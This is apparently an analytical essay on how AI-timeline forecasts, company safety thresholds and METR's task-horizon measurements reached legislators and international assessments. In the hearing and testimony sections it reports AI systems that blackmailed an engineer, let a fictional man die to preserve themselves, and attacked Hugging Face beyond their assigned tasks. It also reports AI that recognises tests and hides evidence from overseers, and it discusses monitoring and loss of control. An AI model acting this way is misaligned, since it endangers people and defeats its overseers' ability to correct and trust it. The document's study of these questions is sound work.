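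Vance treated the question as a serious one, which offers some comfort to readers who wanted the scenario to make a pause respectable. However, Douthat had raised the possibility, and the worry about China was the standard one in Washington. The dilemma Vance described is close to the choice between racing and slowing down in *AI 2027*, but he could have described it in the same words without having read the scenario. The interview shows only that he was exposed to the scenario, though this is the highest level of government at which anyone has documented exposure to a scenario essay.

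When the AI Futures Project released its next essay more than a year later, Axios still introduced the group by mentioning that Vance had read the first one.

### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the CCP held a hearing that people in AI policy saw as a turning point. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* praised members for a level of "situational awareness" that it said would have been unthinkable months earlier. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The hearing came twelve weeks after *AI 2027* and a year after "Situational Awareness", so it is a natural place to look for their influence.

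Nobody at the hearing named either essay. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows what members cited when they raised advanced AI:

| Member | What they raised | Source they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | A wish at OpenAI to build a bunker before releasing AGI | A press report |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | An AI that let a fictional man die to save itself | An Anthropic experiment |
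| Neal Dunn (Republican) | An AI that tried to blackmail an engineer | A witness's newsletter |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | A race for superintelligence that needs the urgency of the Manhattan Project | None |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI that conducts its own research and development | "My understanding" |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Superintelligence as an existential threat | A witness's testimony |

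Krishnamoorthi also played a clip from *The Matrix*. Anthropic's own safety research alarmed members most visibly, and one of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. Krishnamoorthi let slip that Clark had told members at an earlier meeting how Anthropic's model guessed what Clark was leaving out of his diary. A company with a policy staff can brief legislators privately, testify in public and supply the experiments they ask about, which is more than an essayist can usually do.

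Moran's question comes closest to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research. He asked how America could make use of automated research while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that you wouldn't want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. Another witness, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, called AI that builds its successors "the very clear red line" where the danger starts. Moran agreed. He may have gotten the idea from the essay, his staff or Clark, but the transcript doesn't show which.

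Only Clark gave precise dates. In his opening statement, he said he believed "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He later told another member that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, and told Ro Khanna that powerful AI "arrives" in late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast became firmer over an hour and a half without any new evidence, and he never gave a probability.

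Clark used his forecast for planning. When Khanna asked how soon government and industry needed standard tests for dangerous capabilities, Clark counted back from his dates and said ideally within a year. He also applied the forecast to a bill then before Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI. He told Seth Moulton that because time was so short, Congress should keep the option of state laws if there was no federal framework. Moulton hoped the answer would inform his colleagues' votes.

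The Senate rejected the moratorium the following week. Clark's dates were probably not the reason, because Transformer reported that Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and other Republican senators were already trying to remove it. His forecast was cited at this hearing, but *AI 2027* was not mentioned.

Beall was vaguer about timing. He mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is ready for, but didn't say who belonged to it. The argument in his written statement does not depend on a particular year. Beall (2025) distinguished a commercial race with China, which he said America should win, from a race to superintelligence that "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

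Torres raised the Manhattan Project analogy with Clark, who thought it was only half right. Clark said the government was starting from a different place because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but it could still keep essential resources, especially energy and computing, inside the country, as the wartime project had. Zach Nunn, a Republican, used the same analogy approvingly. Both parties had thus taken it up within seven months of the commission's report, though neither Torres nor Nunn said where he had found it.

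Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, was the witness least interested in forecasts. He told members that it was difficult if not impossible to predict how AI would develop, how people would adopt it and what would follow. He thought this uncertainty meant that any international agreement was a long way off. His main fear, which did not depend on AGI arriving, was that Chinese commanders would trust AI to give them the perfect plan for taking Taiwan when it could not. That trust might lead them into a war but be little help in winning it.

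### Officials who did not expect AGI soon

The Trump administration was divided about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The question had practical importance for him and David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", because what counts as winning the AI race depends on when AGI is expected.

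If AGI is two years away and gives its first owner lasting dominance, keeping chips out of China is worth almost any loss of sales. If it is distant, or there is no single point at which one side wins, export controls mainly deprive American companies of customers and push China to develop its own chips. Sacks preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China making its own chips, and he defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan follows this reasoning, emphasizing wide adoption of American products and fewer regulatory barriers. Government policy retained Aschenbrenner's idea of a race with China but not his date for AGI.

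Both sides of this argument have commercial interests. Transformer points out that Nvidia, which sells the chips, also calls export controls misguided, and that Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investment. Anthropic, which supports the controls, competes with Chinese developers.

The doubters have good evidence about China. After Khanna had become the same select committee's senior Democrat, an expert told members that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Brookings, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). They wanted AI to spread as a general-purpose technology through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. According to Transformer, Beijing's "AI Plus" plan doesn't refer to AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state AGI project would require. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring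 development paths for general AI.

This undercuts Helberg's claim about what China is racing towards. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since an American company could build it early whether or not China is trying to. "Proven wrong" was a premature verdict on timing. Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that by September 2026 AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies, and that those companies had begun training AI to do the rest of the research process.

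Other sceptics doubt the expected catastrophe more than the date. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction through the AI race. Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still supported much the same policy as someone who believes the forecasts might. He wanted the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

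### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal called *AI 2040*. Its six authors, who include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, expect superintelligence before 2040 if nobody intervenes, and they want governments to delay it until then. The year in the title is a target, unlike the year in *AI 2027*, which was a forecast.

Axios' *First look* describes a proposed deal among the major powers for a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. Several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence rather than race in secret, and the critical period of development would last perhaps a decade instead of a year. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

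With this proposal, the group has moved from forecasting to campaigning. Its forecasts are now more useful to its policy aims, and sceptics have a reason to scrutinise them more closely. The group did not expect much success in Washington, but Kokotajlo told Axios it was still good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

So far the proposal has reached the press. Bernie Sanders's plan that autumn to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence is similar, but the proposal is for a managed delay rather than a ban, and Sanders has not linked his plan to the essay.

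### What alarmed Congress in 2026

Members of Congress had other reasons to worry by then. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many at the April roundtable were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break into banks, agencies and corporations. Anthropic said it already had this capability. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, looked further ahead and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire" because Congress had not set basic rules. Most of the others talked about things already happening, including chatbots handling sensitive government data, sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in the war with Iran.

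Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned after four months, gave up his equity, and on 8 September posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Within three days, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

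Some of them already had proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with Moran that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Sanders and Greg Casar were drafting their pause proposal. Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee on AI. Moran, who had raised automated research at the House hearing fifteen months earlier, asked for prudent lawmaking that would let AI flourish.

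Coxon's warning contained a date but no model. He reported what his colleagues believed, at some personal sacrifice, and they confirmed it. Legislators who cannot judge a simulation can judge that sort of evidence, which probably explains why one post drew a quicker response from Congress than either essay. But it is weak evidence about the date itself. His colleagues may have formed their views by reading Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, in which case the essays' forecasts reached Congress second-hand and looked like independent confirmation.

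The Republican leadership was unmoved. With four working days left before the election, House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of anything broader. Not every Democrat shared the alarm either. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring in extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Congress had no shared place to take a disputed forecast, and the same legislator still favoured a select committee, arguing that it would be wasteful for each member's staff to learn the subject separately.

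### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that is officially responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Josh Hawley chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim was its senior Democrat.

Kokotajlo told senators that AI companies were already using AI to write their code and were trying to automate the whole research process. His team thought the companies could succeed in any year now, and his own "guess" was a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He was honest in calling the figure a guess, but his five-minute statement did not mention *AI 2027* or name any model, including his own, so senators had nothing to examine.

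He spent longer on an incident in which a "Swarm" of about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents knew this was outside the tasks people had given them, and they had done reasonably well on tests of whether they behaved as intended. He said that if companies automate their research, they will run swarms hundreds of times larger, and people will depend on AI to explain what is going on, like the board of directors of a company with no human staff.

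He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are learning to hack well enough to hide evidence of what they have done.

He asked AI companies to be transparent and to move computing power away from automating AI research. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, got six days on the premises and no access to the other incidents. The request for transparency would make sense on any timeline, since the incidents had already occurred. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested 10% as an example, with the rest available for safety work and customers.

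The second proposal relies far more on the forecast. Cutting research's share of a company's computing from 50% to 10% would reduce research computing to a fifth. Suppose the company's total computing power triples every year. At a constant 10% share, its research computing would regain its original level after about 18 months and then stay 18 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If progress depended on computing alone, a median forecast of late 2028 would move to the middle of 2030. Companies would surely find ways to use their research computing more efficiently, so the real delay might be shorter. An 18-month delay matters a lot to someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate, but a senator who expects automated research in the 2040s has little reason to impose the limit now. Kokotajlo also offered a way to check whether the companies really slow down, which is to see whether their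 progress towards automated research visibly departs from its earlier trend.

Accounts of how the senators responded give little detail. A viewer in Australia who watched the two-hour hearing commented beneath the published statement that Hawley wanted AI companies to be clearly liable for harm they cause. According to the viewer, Kokotajlo thought such liability was necessary but insufficient, because the rewards for reaching AGI first are so large and penalties come so late. The viewer also praised the recommendations of two other witnesses, Paul Ohm and Chris Painter, but did not say what they thought of the 2028 estimate. The forecast was cited in the limited sense that its author read it into the record himself.

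By early December, Transformer was reporting on three larger proposals, none of which had become law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A legislator could support any of these powers without accepting a predicted date for AGI, because they apply to models that companies have built or are about to release.

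The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Kokotajlo's concern, since it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, within months of the date by which Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will have been automated.

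## How AI companies use timelines in their own strategy

The companies that Kokotajlo wants to slow down plan around forecasts too, and they can change their plans without a vote. Their safety policies show what they assume about the timing and speed of AI progress. They also give governments their own forecast dates and hold much of the evidence for them.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

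In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research and explain how each one affects it. They are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Shah and colleagues cite Cotra, Davidson and surveys of AI researchers. The medians they take from these sources all fall in 2040 or later, so the case for 2030 comes from the early end of the distributions. Cotra's 2022 revision, for example, put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%. Shah and colleagues also mention a review of 95 older AI predictions, in which the experts' forecasts contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This literature can support the claim "plausible by 2030", but probably not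 a much stronger one.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says it is plausible that powerful AI will be developed by 2030. It therefore proposes an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards that developers could quickly add to systems they already know how to build. It leaves out foundational research that might take many years, although it accepts that such research could bring greater safety benefits. This is a sensible precaution in case powerful AI arrives early, but it looks worse if powerful AI arrives in 2045, because the slower research would have had time to produce results.

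The 2030 assumption has reached adoption on the four-grade scale, and Shah and colleagues state which choices they based on it. No legislator or regulator has left such a clear record. But a company that builds and sells AI would probably want safeguards that fit its existing systems whatever the date, so the forecast may have changed less than they suggest.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI research could start to speed itself up, and they weigh conflicting results on this, as an IPCC chapter would. The economist William Nordhaus thinks very rapid economic growth is at least a century away, and Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to American GDP over ten years. Davidson and several others think explosive growth is possible. Much depends on the returns to software research, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson put them at 1.25. The best data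 come from computer chess, where Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so even these data don't settle whether the returns exceed 1.

Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway progress is plausible and that they should prepare for it, but they don't say how probable it is. A company can decide whether to prepare without a probability estimate, but a government would want one before deciding whether to restrict research.

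If progress accelerates, people will have little time to notice new problems, so Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the safety work. They acknowledge that a misaligned AI could sabotage that work. They also assume that capabilities rise smoothly with computing power and research effort, which lets them test their methods on current models and leave superintelligence for later. Progress could still be uneven from month to month, since if automated researchers did a year's work in a month, a year's worth of improvement would arrive in that month.

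### Thresholds for automated research

The three leading American developers have each described a level of automated research that calls for stronger safeguards, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (last updated in April 2026). Because none of these thresholds is a date, a company can apply them without trusting any forecast, but it has to measure how fast AI is improving and why.

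| Company | Threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI brings about "double the rate of progress" | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and public risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI is worth as much as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Stronger security |
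| OpenAI, "Critical" | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security at the third of RAND's five levels, and a formal safety argument before release or risky internal use |

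Anthropic gives a worked example for its second test. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automated researchers don't make chips, so if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, which would normally take three years. AI must therefore triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace, as in the *AI 2027* timelines model.

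To apply the test, Anthropic needs to estimate the current rate of progress and the rate it would expect without much help from AI. It also compares the current rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Those generations get older as AI does more of the work. Anthropic must then judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused the difference.

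Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's change log that it reworded this test in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower bar, since doubling research effort doesn't double progress. Two months earlier, the company had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet a previous version of the threshold, but it admitted that this conclusion was becoming harder to reach and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

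OpenAI calls the faster model generation a "lagging indicator", with good reason. Its example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at a fifth of the 2024 time. The threshold applies only after the company has seen this pace continue for "several months". If it waited three months to be sure, it would have built about three more generations by then.

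*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" means. It also says that self-improvement was the only category of dangerous capability for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators when it tested GPT-5.5. It proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Outsiders could check that threshold more easily, but METR would need tasks that take skilled people two months, and AI that can do them might still not speed up research very much.

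The same critique calls OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up too permissive, given that Anthropic's is twofold. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because reaching its threshold triggers a halt, while reaching Anthropic's triggers security, monitoring and disclosure measures and leaves a pause optional.

Google DeepMind's threshold has no number, so its staff must decide what "substantially" means. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the April update as an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

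### The return path to government

In March 2025 Anthropic responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. It told the office to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel laureates in most fields. Its requests included government testing of models for security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, and another 50 gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027. Jack Clark gave the same dates to the House committee three months later.

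The request for electricity depends heavily on the forecast date, because nobody would build that much capacity in two years for a technology expected in the 2040s. More electricity and export controls that hold back Chinese competitors would also help Anthropic's business, whereas government testing would impose costs on Anthropic as well as its rivals. The Action Plan of July 2025 called for more power for data centres and for government evaluation of security risks, but it set no date for AGI. Other companies had also lobbied for electricity, so it is hard to attribute any of these measures to the forecast.

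OpenAI has published dates as goals. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He acknowledged that it might fail. The second goal is close to OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold, so if the company succeeds, it may have to halt development unless it has specified adequate safeguards by then.

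A developer's forecast is partly a statement of intent, which gives it some value that an outsider's lacks. OpenAI knows its budget, its unreleased models and which tasks its researchers can already give those models. But it also needs investors, employees and electricity, and predicting an early date for advanced AI helps it get them.

Officials have trouble separating information from salesmanship in company timelines because they can't see most of the evidence. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information on automated research stays inside the companies. They want companies to publish how well AI performs specific research tasks and how much of their own research they have automated. This would revive an older habit of disclosure. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail. Fist and colleagues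 would keep disclosure of the science voluntary and have Congress require disclosure about risks and incidents. They argue that rivals in America and China already understand most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little.

### The pacing letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

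*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the senior executives who signed an open letter by employees of frontier AI labs. Both companies endorsed the letter. An early count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic employees made up a little under half of the total.

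Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well wipe out humanity, found the letter's wording far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but defended the ambiguity because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. That is probably why so many senior people did. The ambiguity also limits what a government can learn from the letter, because the signatories gave no date or probability and may not agree on either.

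The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter's three claims separately. The first, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, has empirical support. By the institute's figures, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

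It is less clear whether automation is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress thinks full automation might only sustain the current trend, for instance if useful data run short or gains in mathematics don't carry over to messier work.

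The institute's second claim is that automated research would bring serious risks. It considers new weapons that outpace defences, AI that escapes its developers' control, and a company that keeps for itself models far better than those the public can use. It finds these risks plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate with current evidence.

The think tank has the most trouble with the third claim, that the option to pace is a good response, because "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposes a conditional version. The government would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move people and computing power into safety research or into spreading the AI that already exists. Kokotajlo wants a similar shift away from automated research, but he wants it now.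 Under the think tank's version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

People who disagree about timelines can agree on this approach beforehand. Those who think automated research will fizzle out give up very little, since they expect the thresholds never to matter. But somebody outside the companies has to measure when a threshold has been crossed, which even the companies find hard. An international version also needs a way to check what other countries do with their chips. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

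The employees had turned to government because competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. In September, however, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). A private agreement among competitors might break antitrust law, a problem that one of the OpenAI signatories had raised.

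### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published evidence on the question that the Institute for Progress had left open, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The news site Decrypt summarised the finding that month under the headline "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The company's internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

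People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If the other 12% of changes represent 12% of all research tasks, automating them would raise research output by 14% to 47% under Davidson's rule. Overall progress would rise by less because it also depends on chips, and the increase could easily be too small to distinguish from noise in a capability index. The true effect may be larger, since AI also helps with the changes that people steer.

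Seven weeks after the launch of the first Gemini 4 model, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors.

Both accounts can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend may already include a large contribution from AI. A faster release schedule also doesn't require capabilities to grow faster, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Still, the October finding is the better guide until the company publishes newer measurements, because it came from measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion in an interview.

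In an interview, a company that says its AI is improving itself sounds as though it is winning. In a safety report, the same claim could mean that Google DeepMind had reached its own acceleration threshold and needed more expensive security. Each of the company's statements suited it in the setting where it was made. This doesn't make either of them false, but it is a good reason to let outsiders see the index.

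### Salesmanship, capture and cost

Critics suspect that AI companies predict the early arrival of advanced AI to attract investment, or warn about it to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. The money at stake is large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. It also reports that Altman had brought up the pacing of AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was less spontaneous than a petition from worried employees might appear.

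A wish to raise money would explain AI companies' forecast dates better than their warnings. An investor may be excited to hear that AI will automate research by 2028, but not that the government should be able to slow AI development down. Many people who signed the warnings presumably own shares or options that would lose value if it did. But warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is, so signing one is only moderate evidence of sincerity.

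The charge of regulatory capture fits some policies better than others. Expensive licences favour large companies that can afford lawyers. A limit on the most advanced automated research would restrict the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. It could still entrench the leaders if they set the thresholds, which is one reason the Institute for Progress warns against a system that concentrates power in a few companies.

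Companies have also taken precautions that slow them down in a close race. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its newest models. The company put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does.

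However, no timeline prompted them. OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after it found early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The episode is good evidence that a company will slow down after a frightening incident, but not that it will do so because of a forecast. It also tested the framework, under which OpenAI should halt development at a "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company let some Astra training continue under stricter controls and kept many other tasks paused until they met the new standard.

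Anthropic has moved away from the most demanding commitment. Its earlier policy required it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, and the letter's signatories make it too, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

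Company staff could sincerely believe their dates and still be wrong, since they may have taken them from the published forecasts. A more revealing test is whether a company prepares for the date it announces. OpenAI has a public target of March 2028 for its automated researcher. In August it promised to revise the framework that should contain the safeguards for such a system, but it gave no date for the revision.

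## What happens to caveats and revisions on the way to policymakers

Officials can allow for a forecast's weaknesses only if someone tells them what those weaknesses are. Two cases are documented well enough to trace. One is METR's measurement of how fast AI is taking on longer tasks, which went from a research paper to two international assessments and a news agency in about 15 months. The other is the series of dates that the *AI 2027* team has published since April 2025.

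### What METR measured

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of progress that would outlast individual tests, because AI soon scores close to the maximum on most of them. They assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six, such as picking out the script from a list of four files, take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

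They then ran 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on the tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Across the models, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

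The success rate changes the horizon a great deal but hardly affects the trend. At 80% success, the horizons were four to six times shorter than at 50% and doubled every 204 days. A fivefold drop would cut o3's horizon from 110 minutes to 22. If the same curve held at 95% success, o3's horizon would be under four minutes, though Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure such high rates with confidence.

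A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, always fails about a third and has mixed results on the rest.

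Kwa and colleagues were open about the limits of their sample. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although they improved on these about as fast as on the others. The people whose work set the task times were also new to each project. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a task that METR counts as two hours might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

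The researchers themselves left one qualification out of the paper's original title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They added the word "Software" later.

METR has since had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the long run and about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

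*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, with the length of those tasks doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

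### From the study to the news wire

The table follows METR's result through later documents.

| Where it appears | What is growing | Success rate | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Length of software and research tasks | 50%, with 80% also given | Doubles every 207 days (166–240) |
| International AI Safety Report, main text | Length of "well-specified" software tasks | 50% and 80% | Doubles about every seven months |
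| International AI Safety Report, opening summary | Length of "some tasks" that programmers do | "Reliably" | From under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year |
| UN panel, executive summary | Length of "certain software tasks" | None | Doubles every four to seven months |
| UN panel, figure caption and chart | "Complexity" of software and research tasks | None | Doubles every 6.6 months, then every 4.6 |
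| Reuters | AI's "task complexity" | None | Doubles every four to seven months |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, keeps nearly all the important caveats in its main text. The best systems succeed 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The main text also warns that the test tasks leave out the incomplete information and limited resources of real work, and that 80% is probably too low for many professional uses. The list of key developments at the front describes the same 80% as "reliably", so a minister who reads only that list would think the systems more dependable than the main text suggests.

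The UN scientific panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026. Its executive summary gives no success rate, and the word "certain" is all that remains of METR's caveats about the tasks. The range of four to seven months is easy to misread as a margin of error. The panel's chart shows two periods, with slower growth before October 2024 and faster growth since, so the midpoint of the range matches neither period's rate.

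The panel adapted that chart from Epoch AI, not from METR. Its label says that horizons have been doubling "almost 50% faster" since October 2024, whereas Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the acceleration as 40%. The doubling times on the chart imply 43%. The discrepancy is small, but the figure grew slightly when it was copied into a formal assessment. The caption also refers to the "complexity" of tasks instead of their length, a word Bengio and colleagues also use once.

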